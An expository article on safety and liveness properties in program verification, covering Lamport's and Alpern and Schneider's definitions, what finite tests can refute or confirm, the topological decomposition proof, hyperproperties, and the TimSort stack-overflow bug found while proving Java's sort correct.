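# Safety and liveness properties and the limits of finite tests

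## Runs, requirements and what a test observes

A safety property requires that something bad never happens while a program runs, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For example, "the program never divides by zero" is a safety property, and "the program eventually finishes" is a liveness property. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs in which several processes run at the same time. Software engineers have since adopted them for many kinds of systems that have to keep running.

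The distinction matters for testing because a test ends, while a program's behaviour often continues. If a program divides by zero during an hour-long test, the tester has found a fault that nothing the program does later can undo. But if the program just hasn't finished by the end of the hour, the tester can't conclude that it never will, since it might finish a minute later. The extent of this difference and its exceptions depend on exact definitions, which are easier to follow with a small program as an example.

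### A lock shared by two processes

Two processes, A and B, use the same printer. If both print at once, their pages get mixed up. So they share a variable named lock, which starts out free, and each process goes round the same four lines for ever:

```
1  if lock = taken, go back to 1
2  lock := taken
3  print a page
4  lock := free, go back to 1
```

At each step, one of the two processes carries out one line. The scheduler, the part of the operating system that allocates processor time, determines which process moves, and the programmer has no control over this. The state of the program consists of the line each process has reached and the value of the lock. At the start, both processes are on line 1 and the lock is free, written (1, 1, free).

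A run is the infinite sequence of states that a program passes through. The lock program never stops, so its runs are already infinite. For programs that do stop, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats the final state forever so that one definition covers both cases. A prefix is a finite beginning of a run.

A property is a set of runs. People normally state a requirement as a sentence, which picks out the set of runs for which it is true. Mutual exclusion, the requirement that the two processes never print at the same time, is the set of all infinite sequences of states in which A and B are never both on line 3. This program cannot produce most of those sequences, such as the ones in which the lock flips back and forth for no reason. A program has a property if all its runs are in the set, so a single run outside the set means the program lacks it.

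The lock program lacks mutual exclusion. The trouble is the gap between line 1, where a process checks the lock, and line 2, where it takes it. Let A check, then B check, then A take the lock, then B take it too:

(1, 1, free) → (2, 1, free) → (2, 2, free) → (3, 2, taken) → (3, 3, taken)

After four steps both processes are printing. The usual repair is to join lines 1 and 2 into one indivisible step, so that a process that finds the lock free takes it at once and goes to line 3. The second process then can't run between those two lines, so mutual exclusion holds. The repaired lock has a different fault, which no test can expose.

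### How the two terms came about

Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that he started writing multiprocess algorithms in 1973 and quickly learned how easy it was to get them wrong. The model for proving them correct was a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd about ordinary programs, which have one process, start with an input and should stop with an output. Floyd proved two properties of such programs. Partial correctness means that if the input meets a stated condition, the program can stop only with an output that meets another stated condition. Termination means that the program stops. Both are necessary, because a program that loops forever never stops with a wrong output and is therefore partially correct.

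Most multiprocess algorithms should never stop. A lock is a typical example, since it has failed if it halts. Floyd's two properties, partial correctness and termination, therefore didn't fit, so Lamport generalized both. His 1977 paper defines a safety property, such as partial correctness, as one which "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property, such as termination, as one which states that something must happen. The names came from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent systems, where they have narrower or different meanings.

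These descriptions stayed informal for several years. Lamport dates the rigorous definition of safety to his own work of 1984 and that of liveness to Alpern and Schneider's paper of 1985, which also showed that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety differs slightly from Lamport's, which assumed that a run can stay in the same state for a few extra steps without affecting whether it meets a requirement. They dropped that assumption because they thought safety should include requirements such as "the value of x differs in any two successive states", which a run breaks by staying in the same state.

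### The definitions

The idea behind the formal version of safety is that a bad thing, once it has happened, has happened for good. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a bad prefix, meaning a prefix after which every continuation is outside P as well. Write S^ω for the set of all infinite sequences of states, and σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ. Then P is a safety property when

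```
for every σ in S^ω:  if σ is not in P, then there is an i such that
                     σᵢβ is not in P for any β in S^ω
```

Mutual exclusion is a safety property. The five states in which A and B collide make up a bad prefix, because the pages are already mixed up, whatever the processes do afterwards. Alpern and Schneider also list deadlock freedom, where the bad thing is a state in which each process waits for the other. This could happen if printing took two locks and each process held one. For partial correctness, the bad thing is stopping with a wrong output. For first-come-first-served, it is serving a request while an earlier one still waits. In each case, an observer can identify the moment when the bad thing happened.

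A liveness property is one that no prefix rules out. However the program has behaved so far, some continuation still satisfies the requirement:

```
for every finite sequence of states α:  there is a β in S^ω


such that αβ is in P
```

Termination is a liveness property, since a program that has run for a year might still stop at the next step. So is starvation freedom, which requires that a process make progress infinitely often. For the lock, this means that A and B each get to print infinitely many times.

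The repaired lock does not guarantee starvation freedom. In one possible run, A takes the lock, and B then gets a turn, finds the lock taken and stays on line 1. A prints, frees the lock and takes it again before B's next turn. This can repeat for ever, in which case B never prints a page. When proving liveness, Lamport excludes runs in which one process never gets a turn, but that does not exclude this run, because B gets infinitely many turns, all while A holds the lock. An observer could not say at any point in the run that starvation freedom had failed, because B might still print shortly afterwards.

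A bad thing happens at an identifiable point in a run, whereas a good thing can be spread over the whole run. In starvation freedom, for example, the good thing is an infinite collection of events. Alpern and Schneider argue that no wider definition of liveness would make sense, because if some prefix made a property impossible to satisfy, that prefix would be a bad thing the property forbids, and the property would be at least partly one of safety. They admit that this is an argument and not a proof, since "good thing" and "bad thing" were never precise terms.

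The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that allows every run. Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no run can violate a property that is both. Many requirements are neither, for example "the processes never print at the same time, and each of them prints infinitely often".

### A test as a prefix with a verdict

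To test a program is to start it, watch it for a finite time and compare what happened with the requirement. What the tester has at the end is a prefix. The field of run-time verification, which studies how to check programs while they run, has worked out what a prefix can settle. A convenient account is that of Havelund and Peled (2023), in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*. There are three possible verdicts on a requirement, and each depends on the continuations of the prefix:

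- no, if every continuation violates the requirement (Havelund and Peled's word is "refuted");
- yes, if every continuation satisfies it ("established");
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains that judging the prefix as if it were the whole run would be a mistake, because the system's behaviour is still infinite and only the observation is finite. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) proves that a yes or a no is permanent under the stricter reading, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one. An undecided verdict may later become a yes or a no, or may stay undecided for ever.

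Ordinary test software reports only "pass" or "fail", but when the requirement is a safety property on a program that keeps running, a pass means the verdict is undecided. Suppose the scheduler happens to give each process long turns, so that the faulty lock runs for a million steps without a collision. The verdict on mutual exclusion is still undecided, as it was after the first step. The million steps may well make the tester more confident (Havelund and Peled allow that sampling runs increases belief in a system's reliability), but confidence is a matter of degree, and increasing it doesn't change the verdict.

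How these three verdicts apply depends heavily on the requirement. Below, p stands for any condition that an observer can check by looking at a single state.

"Never p" is the typical safety property. A test of it returns "no" at the first state in which p holds and is undecided until then, so it can never return "yes".

The verdict on an "eventually p" property, such as "the lock eventually gets taken", is undecided until p holds, which here means until a process takes the lock. From then on it is yes, and it can never be no. A property is a guarantee property, also called a co-safety property, if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that already shows this. The negation of a safety property is always a guarantee property, and the negation of a guarantee property is always a safety property.

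The property "p for two steps" means that p holds in the first two states, so an observer who has seen those states can tell whether the property holds. A property is finitary if some fixed number of steps always settles it. Finitary properties are both safety properties and guarantee properties, because an observer can detect any violation or satisfaction within that number of steps. The class gets little attention, and the diagram in *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the software library Spot, leaves it unnamed.

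"Every request gets an answer" is a response property, and no finite prefix of a run can show whether the run satisfies it. Any prefix can be followed by an endless stream of answers, which satisfies the property because every earlier request is then answered, or by a request and then endless silence, which violates it. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls a prefix "ugly" if no finite extension of it can settle whether the property holds. For the response property every prefix is ugly, including the empty one, so a tester knows before starting that observing the run will not give a verdict.

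All of this assumes that the observer knows nothing about the program, so that any state might follow any other. Bollig states this assumption openly. An observer who knows more about the program can decide more. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while, gives exactly one signal, either "r" or "error", and then idles forever. Someone who knows this and sees "r" can conclude that no error ever occurs, a safety property that observation alone could never confirm.

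In the everyday case, the program stops, and the tester knows the rest of the run because the last state repeats forever. The tester can then decide whether that run has any given property. If a calculation ends without dividing by zero, the test has confirmed "never divides by zero" for that input. If it exits without printing its result, the test has refuted "eventually prints the result". Finite observation causes difficulties only when a run is still going and the tester has to stop watching.

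### What remains unseen

A test does not show how the same run continues after the tester stops watching, or what happens in other runs, where the inputs or the order of steps differ. A longer test shows more of the same run but nothing of the others. Additional tests show parts of other runs, but they still don't show what happens in any run after observation stops.

The lock program has no inputs, but it has many possible runs because the scheduler chooses between two processes at each step. A run of n steps can be scheduled in 2ⁿ ways, which is about a million for 20 steps and about 10³⁰ for 100. In 1977 Lamport gave this as the reason for turning to proofs, writing that the number of possible execution sequences "makes exhaustive testing impossible". Model checking examines all the runs of a mathematical model of the system. As Havelund and Peled point out, a run-time check examines one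 execution at a time and can't offer the same assurance.

Some requirements can be broken only by several runs taken together. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, consider the rule that a server able to begin by receiving a query must not also be able to begin by closing the connection. A single run begins in only one way, so it takes two runs to break this rule, one that begins with a query and one that begins with a close. The rule concerns what the server could do, so it isn't a set of acceptable runs in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

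Even two runs don't always show that a system breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that, after receiving a query, a server that can answer it must not also be able to ask for more memory. In one run the server receives a query and answers it, and in another it receives the same query and asks for memory. Both runs started from the same state, but the query may have led to a state where only the answer was possible in the first run and a state where only the memory request was possible in the second. The rule may therefore still hold. For the same reason, repeating a test may not reproduce the same run.

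When a requirement is a set of runs, one run outside the set is enough to show that a program violates it, but confirming that the program satisfies it takes all of the program's runs. Combined with the verdicts on single runs, this gives the following results for runs that are still going, assuming the observer knows nothing that would rule out a continuation.

| Requirement | Can a prefix refute it on one run? | Can a prefix confirm it on one run? | Can finitely many tests refute it for the program? | Can finitely many tests confirm it for the program? |
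|---|---|---|---|---|
| never p | yes | no | yes | no |
| eventually p | no | yes | no | only if they cover every input and schedule |
| p for two steps | yes | yes | yes | only if they cover every input and schedule |
| every request gets an answer | no | no | no | no |

Tests can sometimes meet the condition of covering every input and schedule. One example is the requirement that the faulty lock eventually gets taken. In any three steps, one of the two processes must get at least two turns, and the first process to get two turns will check the lock and take it. There are eight ways to schedule three steps, and every infinite run of the program begins with one of them. A tester who can force the scheduler through all eight will get a verdict of yes each time, which shows that the requirement holds for the program.

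This no longer works when the number of possibilities is unlimited. Suppose each process starts by counting down from a number that the user types in, which can be as large as the user likes. Every test still ends in a yes if the tester waits long enough, but no finite set of tests covers all the numbers. To confirm that the program meets the requirement, someone has to reason about the countdown.

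According to a well-known slogan that goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is right for a safety property of a program that keeps running. It overstates what testing can do for liveness, since the starving process in the repaired lock is a real bug and no test of any length can show its presence. (A tester who gives up after thirty seconds and reports a failure has tested a deadline, which is a different requirement.) In other cases the slogan is too pessimistic. A test can confirm "eventually p" on the run it observes, though not for untried inputs, and eight short tests were enough to settle one question about the faulty lock conclusively.

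### Why "guarantee" and "liveness" overlap

"Eventually p" is a guarantee property, because any run that satisfies it has a prefix that shows this, and also a liveness property, because no prefix rules it out. The two terms come from different classifications. Lamport's divides safety from liveness. The computer scientists Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli later set out another in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, with safety and guarantee at the bottom, combinations of these above them, and response properties higher still. Havelund and Peled describe the two schemes as orthogonal.

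Havelund and Peled also relate these terms by asking whether a property's violations always, sometimes or never show in a prefix, and whether its satisfactions do. Violations of a safety property always show, and those of a liveness property never do. For a guarantee property, satisfactions always show. The three possible answers to each question give nine combinations, and Havelund and Peled give an example of each. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) states the six underlying conditions in symbols. "The lock eventually gets taken, and the processes never print at the same time" is one of the mixed cases. A prefix can show two processes printing at the same time, but it can't show that the lock stays free for ever, and no prefix can confirm the whole requirement.

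Neither the class of guarantee properties nor the class of liveness properties contains the other. "The lock is free at the start and eventually gets taken" is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, because a run that starts with the lock taken has already violated it. Starvation freedom is a liveness property but not a guarantee property, because no finite number of printed pages confirms that more will follow.

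The field's use of "liveness" isn't entirely settled either. Amjad and colleagues remark that guarantee could replace Alpern and Schneider's definition as the formal version of Lamport's original idea that something must happen, and that some work uses it that way. Under that reading, a test can always confirm a liveness property on a run that satisfies it. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, which is standard, a test can do so for "the program eventually finishes" but not for "every request gets an answer".

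## Why every requirement on single runs splits into a safety part and a liveness part

The requirement "the processes never print at the same time, and each of them prints infinitely often" splits easily, because "and" joins a safety property to a liveness property. Many requirements are not worded as two separate parts, but Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A run meets the requirement exactly when it satisfies both properties. Any requirement on single runs therefore has one part that a test can refute and another that no test can refute, though either part may be trivial.

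The proof uses a few terms from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits. Alpern and Schneider credit the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin with the idea of applying topology to runs.

### Runs as points in a space

We can treat each run as a point, with two runs near each other if they agree for a long time before they differ. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two runs as 2⁻ⁿ if they agree on exactly their first n states. Runs that differ from the first state on are at distance 1, and runs that agree on only their first three states are at distance 1/8.

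A basic open set consists of all the runs that begin with a given prefix. At the end of a test, the tester knows only that the run is in the basic open set of the prefix they saw. A longer test narrows the set.

An open set is any union of basic open sets, including an infinite union. The property "the lock eventually gets taken" is open. For every prefix that ends with a process taking the lock, the runs that begin with that prefix form a basic open set, and the property is the union of these sets. In general, the open sets are the guarantee properties, because a run belongs to a union of basic open sets exactly when one of its prefixes determines a set in that union.

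A closed set is the complement of an open set, and the closed sets are the safety properties. Suppose P is closed and σ is a run outside P. The runs outside P form an open set, so some basic open set contains σ and lies entirely outside P. This set contains every run that begins with a certain prefix of σ. Every continuation of that prefix violates P, so σ has a bad prefix. The same steps in reverse show that every safety property is closed.

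A property is closed if, whenever runs that satisfy it approach a limit, the limit satisfies it too. For example, a process might first take the lock at step 1 in one run, at step 2 in the next, at step 3 in the next, and so on. These runs get closer and closer to the run in which the lock stays free forever. Each of them satisfies "the lock eventually gets taken", but their limit does not, so the property isn't closed. A tester who has watched a free lock for a million steps can't tell whether it will be taken later or never.

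Finally, a set is dense if it has a member in every basic open set. This means that for every prefix, some run in the set begins with it, which is the definition of liveness.

In any topology, the intersection of finitely many open sets is open, but the intersection of infinitely many need not be. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the topology of runs through an observer who sees one state at a time, and the same observer can illustrate this rule. If a run satisfies ten guarantee properties, the observer can confirm them all after waiting for the last one. If there are infinitely many, the observer may have to wait forever. Starvation freedom is an example, since it requires at least i pages from each process for every number i.

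### The proof

A run can violate a property P in two ways. Either it has a bad prefix, or it violates P without any of its prefixes showing this. The proof separates these two kinds of violation. It starts from the closure of P, which is the set of all runs that have no bad prefix:

```
cl(P) = all runs σ such that, for every i,
        σᵢβ is in P for some β in S^ω
```

1. P is contained in cl(P). If a run is in P, none of its prefixes is bad, because the run itself is a continuation that satisfies P.
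2. cl(P) is a safety property. If a run is outside cl(P), it has a prefix α that is bad for P. Every run that begins with α has this bad prefix too, so all of them are outside cl(P).
3. Let L be the set of all runs except those that are in cl(P) but not in P. In other words, L contains the runs in P and the runs outside cl(P).
4. L is a liveness property. Take any prefix α. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is in L. If none is, then α is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside cl(P), and this also puts them in L.
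5. P is the intersection of cl(P) and L. Every run in P is in both. Conversely, a run in L is either in P or outside cl(P), so if it is also in cl(P), it must be in P.

The safety part of a requirement P is that no finite prefix of the run rules P out, and the liveness part is that P holds if no finite prefix rules it out.

One example is "the lock is free at the start and eventually gets taken". *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) analyses a requirement of this form, taken from Martin Rem. Any prefix that begins with a free lock has a continuation in which a process takes it, so the closure, which is the safety part, is "the lock is free at the start". The runs outside the closure are those that begin with the lock taken. Adding them to the original property gives the liveness part, "the lock is taken at some point".

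The same property may split in other ways, but Manolios and Trefler prove that the closure is the strongest safety property any split can use, and that L is the weakest property that can be paired with it. They point out that safety properties are often easier to check automatically, so it helps to put as much of a requirement as possible into the safety part.

People who write specifications don't always use the closure of the whole specification as its safety part. Suppose a specification contains the safety property "x never decreases" and the liveness property "whenever x is 5, it is 0 at some later time". Together they imply that x is never 5, because x could not fall to 0 afterwards. A test in which x reaches 5 therefore refutes the specification, but a tester who checks only the part labelled "safety" will miss it. Checking the closure would catch it, because the closure requires that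 x is never 5.

### "Until" and total correctness

In the logic of programs, "E1 holds until E2 happens" normally means that E2 eventually happens and that E1 holds at every moment before then. For example, a washing machine should keep its door locked until the wash has finished. Alpern and Schneider split this into the safety property "the door never unlocks before the wash has finished" and the liveness property "the wash eventually finishes".

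A test refutes the safety part if the door opens in the middle of a wash. No test can refute the liveness part, even if the machine would fill and drain forever behind a locked door and never finish the wash. If the wash does finish with the door locked throughout, a test can confirm that the run meets the whole requirement, because nothing that happens later can change that.

The five steps above produce a slightly weaker liveness part, "the wash finishes or the door unlocks first". It works just as well, because the safety part excludes the extra runs this weaker part allows.

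Total correctness is the requirement that a program, given an input that meets a stated condition, stops with a correct output. Its safety part is partial correctness and its liveness part is termination. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, use it to illustrate a mechanical way of finding the split. They express the requirement as a Büchi automaton, a device that reads a run state by state and moves among finitely many nodes, some of which carry a mark. The automaton accepts a run if it visits marked nodes infinitely often. If it has no move for the next state of the run, it rejects. The automaton for total correctness has a start node and three others:

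- "excused" (marked), where it stays for ever if the input doesn't meet the condition;
- "working" (unmarked), where it stays while the program is still running;
- "finished" (marked), where it stays once the program has stopped with a correct output.

The automaton has no move for a program that stops with a wrong output. It can therefore reject a run either at a definite step, because a move is missing, or because it stays at "working" forever, which no single step can show.

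To get the safety part, Alpern and Schneider delete any node from which the automaton can't reach a marked one (here there are none) and mark all the rest. The resulting automaton accepts a program that never halts and rejects only wrong outputs, so it expresses partial correctness. To get the liveness part, they keep the original marks, add a marked node that accepts everything, and direct all the missing moves to it. This automaton accepts wrong outputs and rejects only programs that never halt, so it expresses termination for inputs that meet the condition.

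A test can refute only the safety part, by catching the program as it stops with a wrong output.

### The program that does nothing

Suppose a programmer replaces the four lines of the lock program with a single one:

```
1  go back to 1
```

Many requirements of the form "never p" restrict what a program may do without requiring it to do anything, so an idle program easily meets them. If two processes do nothing, they never print at the same time, serve a later request before an earlier one, divide by zero or stop with a wrong output. A tester who checks only these requirements can watch the program for a year without finding a fault, and a proof wouldn't reveal one either, because the program satisfies them all.

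Liveness properties such as starvation freedom rule out the idle program, since neither process ever prints a page. But liveness properties are not enough by themselves either. If both processes print whenever they get a turn, without checking the lock, each prints infinitely often and the pages get mixed up.

Some safety properties force a program to act. One is Alpern and Schneider's example "the value of x differs in any two successive states," which an idle program violates at the second state. Another is a deadline, such as "A prints a page within 1,000 steps." Testers can use deadlines to catch an idle program, but a program that would have printed at step 1,001 also fails.

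### Two liveness properties can add up to a safety property

Alpern and Schneider's second, stranger theorem is that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the program has at least two possible states. Plotkin had already shown this for properties expressible in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, and Alpern and Schneider generalized his result.

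The proof takes two different states, a and b. Let Lₐ be the set of runs that end in an infinite repetition of a, and let L_b be the same for b. Both are liveness properties, since any prefix can continue with a's for ever or with b's for ever. They have no run in common. Adding runs to a liveness property leaves it a liveness property, so P ∪ Lₐ and P ∪ L_b are liveness properties too, and

```
(P ∪ Lₐ) ∩ (P ∪ L_b)  =  P ∪ (Lₐ ∩ L_b)  =  P
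```

Mutual exclusion shows how odd this is. One of its two liveness parts is "the processes never print at the same time, or the program eventually stays in state a for ever", and the other has b in place of a. A test run in which both processes print at the same time refutes neither part alone, because the program could still settle in either state, but it refutes the two together, because the program can't settle in both.

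In a footnote, Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin was unhappy with their definition for a closely related reason: the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, "the program ends up in a for ever" and "the program ends up in b for ever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both, so their intersection is ruled out before the program takes a step. The intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property.

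Alpern and Schneider considered two stricter definitions and rejected both because they exclude requirements that ought to count as liveness. Under "absolute liveness", a run that satisfies the property must still satisfy it when any prefix is added before it. This excludes "every request gets an answer", because a run without requests satisfies that property but fails it when added after an unanswered request. "Uniform liveness" requires a single continuation that makes the run satisfy the property after every prefix. This excludes "if the lock is free at the start, it eventually stays free for ever, and otherwise it eventually stays taken for ever", because the right continuation depends on whether the lock was free at the start.

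Neither definition would have answered Plotkin's objection, because Lₐ and L_b satisfy both definitions and still have no run in common. The objection matters in practice because a tester who has shown that no test can refute any one of several requirements can't conclude that no test can refute their combination.

### The 2026 proof from definitive prefixes

Amjad and colleagues reach the first theorem from the tester's side. They start with definitive prefixes, which are the finite prefixes that justify the verdict "yes" for P. They call the set of runs in P that have such a prefix the guarantee kernel of P. It is the largest guarantee property inside P. For "the wash finishes, or the door stays locked for ever", the kernel consists of the runs in which the wash finishes. A run in which the wash never finishes and the door stays locked also satisfies the requirement, but it has no definitive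 prefix.

Removing the kernel from P leaves a property that no prefix can confirm. A prefix confirming that a run belongs to this remainder would also confirm P, so the run would have been in the kernel. Amjad and colleagues call such a property a morbidity property. Every property is therefore the union of a guarantee property and a morbidity property.

Alpern and Schneider's theorem follows from applying this result to the runs that violate P. These runs divide into a guarantee property (the violations that can be detected from a finite prefix) and a morbidity property (the rest). P consists of the runs in neither set, so it is the intersection of their complements. The complement of a guarantee property is a safety property, and the complement of a morbidity property is a liveness property.

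All the paper's definitions and proofs, over 2,900 lines, are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. This is useful mainly because the same checked definitions now cover the verdicts that a test can return, the topology and the split, and other researchers can build on them. Nobody seriously doubted the split itself, a five-step argument from 1985. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor had published an earlier part of the work, *Definitive Set Semantics for LTL3* (2024), in a public archive of Isabelle proofs.

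### Requirements that compare runs

Both theorems apply to sets of runs, so they don't cover requirements that compare runs, such as the earlier rule about how a server may begin. Many security requirements compare runs. Suppose a sign-up program reads a name and a password and then prints a message. The message should reveal nothing about the password, but a faulty version prints "Saved" if the password has fewer than ten characters and "Done" otherwise.

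No set of acceptable runs can express this requirement. A program that always prints "Saved" reveals nothing, so the set would have to include all its runs. The same goes for a program that always prints "Done". But every run of the faulty program is also a run of one of these two programs, so its runs would all be in the set and it would pass.

Clarkson and Schneider call these wider requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. Since a program corresponds to the set of its runs, a hyperproperty amounts to a list of acceptable programs. Ordinary properties are the special case in which a program is on the list if each of its runs is acceptable by itself.

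Although no single run of the sign-up program refutes the requirement, two runs can:

| | Name (public) | Password (secret) | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Ada | rose | Saved |
| Run 2 | Ada | chrysanthemum | Done |

*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a simple form of the rule, known as non-interference, under which any two runs with the same public inputs should produce the same observable output. These two runs have the same name but different messages, so they violate the rule, and nothing the program does later, in these runs or in others, can undo the violation.

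For hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can restart the system at any time and so collect a finite set of prefixes, much as a tester does. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every program that violates it can produce some finite set of prefixes that no acceptable program could produce. If k prefixes are always enough to show a violation, it is a k-safety hyperproperty. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, and the rule about passwords has k = 2.

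Other requirements need more runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are necessary to reconstruct it, and can output a share. The requirement that the system never reveal all k shares across all its runs is a k-safety hyperproperty. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) considers programs that are allowed to leak a little information. For one measure of leakage, the requirement to leak at most q bits, where q is a whole number, is a (2^q + 1)-safety hyperproperty. This gives two runs for q = 0, as in the password example, and three for q = 1, since one bit can distinguish two outputs but not three. Showing that a program exceeds a limit of ten bits may take 1,025 runs.

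Testers and provers can turn a k-safety hyperproperty into an ordinary safety property by running k copies of the program side by side. For the sign-up program, they would give two copies the same name and different passwords and require that the messages never differ. One run of the doubled program can refute that requirement. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works for every k-safety hyperproperty. They also extended the topology to sets of runs and showed that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. *Formalization of security* (2026) reports that relatively few computer-checked developments deal with hyperproperties.

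Whether a test can refute "the output reveals nothing" depends on how the requirement is defined. The two-run rule is too strict for programs that make random choices, since their output may vary for reasons unrelated to the secret. A looser version requires only that the possible outputs be the same whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It meets the looser requirement because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the bit is. A system that always outputs the secret bit violates the requirement, but no finite set of runs can prove that this or any other system does so. Even if every output so far has matched the bit, the next run might produce the other value.

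Averages cause the same difficulty. "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second" is a liveness hyperproperty, because a further run with enough quick responses could always bring the mean down. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) shows that even within one run, no prefix can refute a claim that the long-run average is at least, or at most, a given value. A limit on the longest response time, by contrast, is an ordinary safety property, because a single late response refutes it.

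## A sorting routine that must never crash: TimSort

The faulty lock can fail within four steps, so a tester who controls the scheduler soon sees two processes printing at once. TimSort, a list-sorting routine, also violated a simple safety property, "never crashes", but no one reported the fault for more than ten years. Tim Peters designed the routine for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer, two of the researchers who investigated the fault, estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services sort with TimSort.

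### How TimSort merges

Many lists are partly in order before anyone sorts them, and TimSort takes advantage of this. It goes through the list from left to right and divides it into stretches that are already sorted, reversing any that descend. If a stretch is too short, the routine sorts the next few elements into it. In Java, every stretch except possibly the last therefore has at least 16 elements. (Programmers call these stretches "runs", but they have nothing to do with the runs of a program.)

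TimSort then merges the stretches into one. Repeatedly merging a very long stretch with a very short one would waste time, so TimSort delays some merges. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged stretches on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, called the top. Each length should be greater than the length directly above it and greater than the sum of the two lengths directly above it.

Adding a new stretch can break this relation, and the routine then merges stretches near the top to restore it. Let C, D and E be the top three lengths, with E at the top. The Java version repeated these steps:

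1. If C ≤ D + E, merge D with the shorter of C and E.
2. Otherwise, if D ≤ E, merge D and E.
3. Otherwise, stop merging and look for the next stretch.

The relation was meant to keep the stack short. If the top length is at least 16, the one below it must be at least 17, the next at least 34 (more than 16 + 17), and the next at least 52. The lengths grow so fast that even the longest possible Java array, with about two billion elements, needs at most 39 places on the stack. Java's programmers wanted to reserve as little memory as possible, so they gave the stack a fixed size of 40 places for long arrays and fewer for shorter ones. If the routine tried to add a 41st length, the sort would crash.

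### A sequence that breaks the relation

De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give a small example. The stack holds four lengths that satisfy the relation, written here with the top on the right, and the routine adds a stretch of length 30:

```
120, 80, 25, 20        the relation holds
120, 80, 25, 20, 30    add 30
120, 80, 45, 30        merge 25 and 20, since 25 ≤ 20 + 30 and 25 < 30
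```

The routine now checks the top three lengths again. It stops merging because 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the relation no longer holds at the bottom of the stack, where the routine didn't check.

The list still comes out sorted after one such break, but the lengths on the stack can now be smaller than the programmers assumed, so the stack may need to hold more of them for a list of the same size. A crash requires many of these breaks in a single sort.

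### A proof that would not go through

The fault first became known in 2013, according to ERCIM News' *Java bug fixed with formal methods*. Java's developers responded by enlarging the stack for medium-sized arrays from 19 places to 24 and marked the fault as fixed.

De Gouw and his colleagues had already proved two simpler sorting routines correct with KeY, a program that helps people construct and check proofs about Java code. They chose TimSort because they wanted something difficult to prove. They wrote the relation between the lengths as a formal condition and tried to prove that merging restores it. The relation held for the third length from the top, and for the fifth and all those below it, but KeY could not derive it for the fourth, which is 120 in the example above.

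A failed proof doesn't show that a statement is false, since the statement may only need a better proof. To show that the routine could crash, the researchers needed an actual array. They worked out a sequence of lengths that would repeatedly break the relation, and wrote a program to turn it into an array. The code is in their 2015 OpenJDK bug report, *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays* (OpenJDK develops the open-source version of Java). The program fills the array with zeros and puts a 1 at the end of each stretch, so lengths of 2, 3 and 4 give 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1.

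| Elements in the array | Places the stack needs | Places Java provided |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

Java's sort crashed on an array of 67,108,864 elements. De Gouw and colleagues give this as the smallest failing array, but their worst-case analysis later turned out to contain an error, so a somewhat smaller one may exist. Before the 2013 change, 65,536 elements were enough to cause a crash.

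Size only partly explains why ordinary tests missed the fault. Randomly shuffled lists are an obvious way to test a sorting routine, but they almost never contain long sorted stretches, so TimSort extends nearly all their stretches to the same minimum length. The relation can break only when the routine merges the second and third stretches from the top, which it does only if the top stretch is longer than the third. This never happens when all the new stretches are equally long, so even huge shuffled lists are very unlikely to break the relation.

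The fault is hard to test for even when the tester knows about it. Java's own test program for it, Debian's *TimSortStackSize2.java*, sets aside 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory for its largest cases, which a comment describes as "not for regular execution on all platforms". OpenJDK's *java/util/Arrays/TimSortStackSize2.java fails with OOM* (2024) reports that this test failed because it ran out of memory.

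### Why the first patch was still wrong

De Gouw and colleagues proposed either enlarging the stack again, from 40 places to 49, or correcting the merging so that it restores the relation everywhere. They preferred the second repair, which Python, Android and two other projects adopted. Java's developers chose the larger stack and, in OpenJDK's *(array) Review TimSort implementations*, put off correcting the merging until someone had measured how the change would affect speed.

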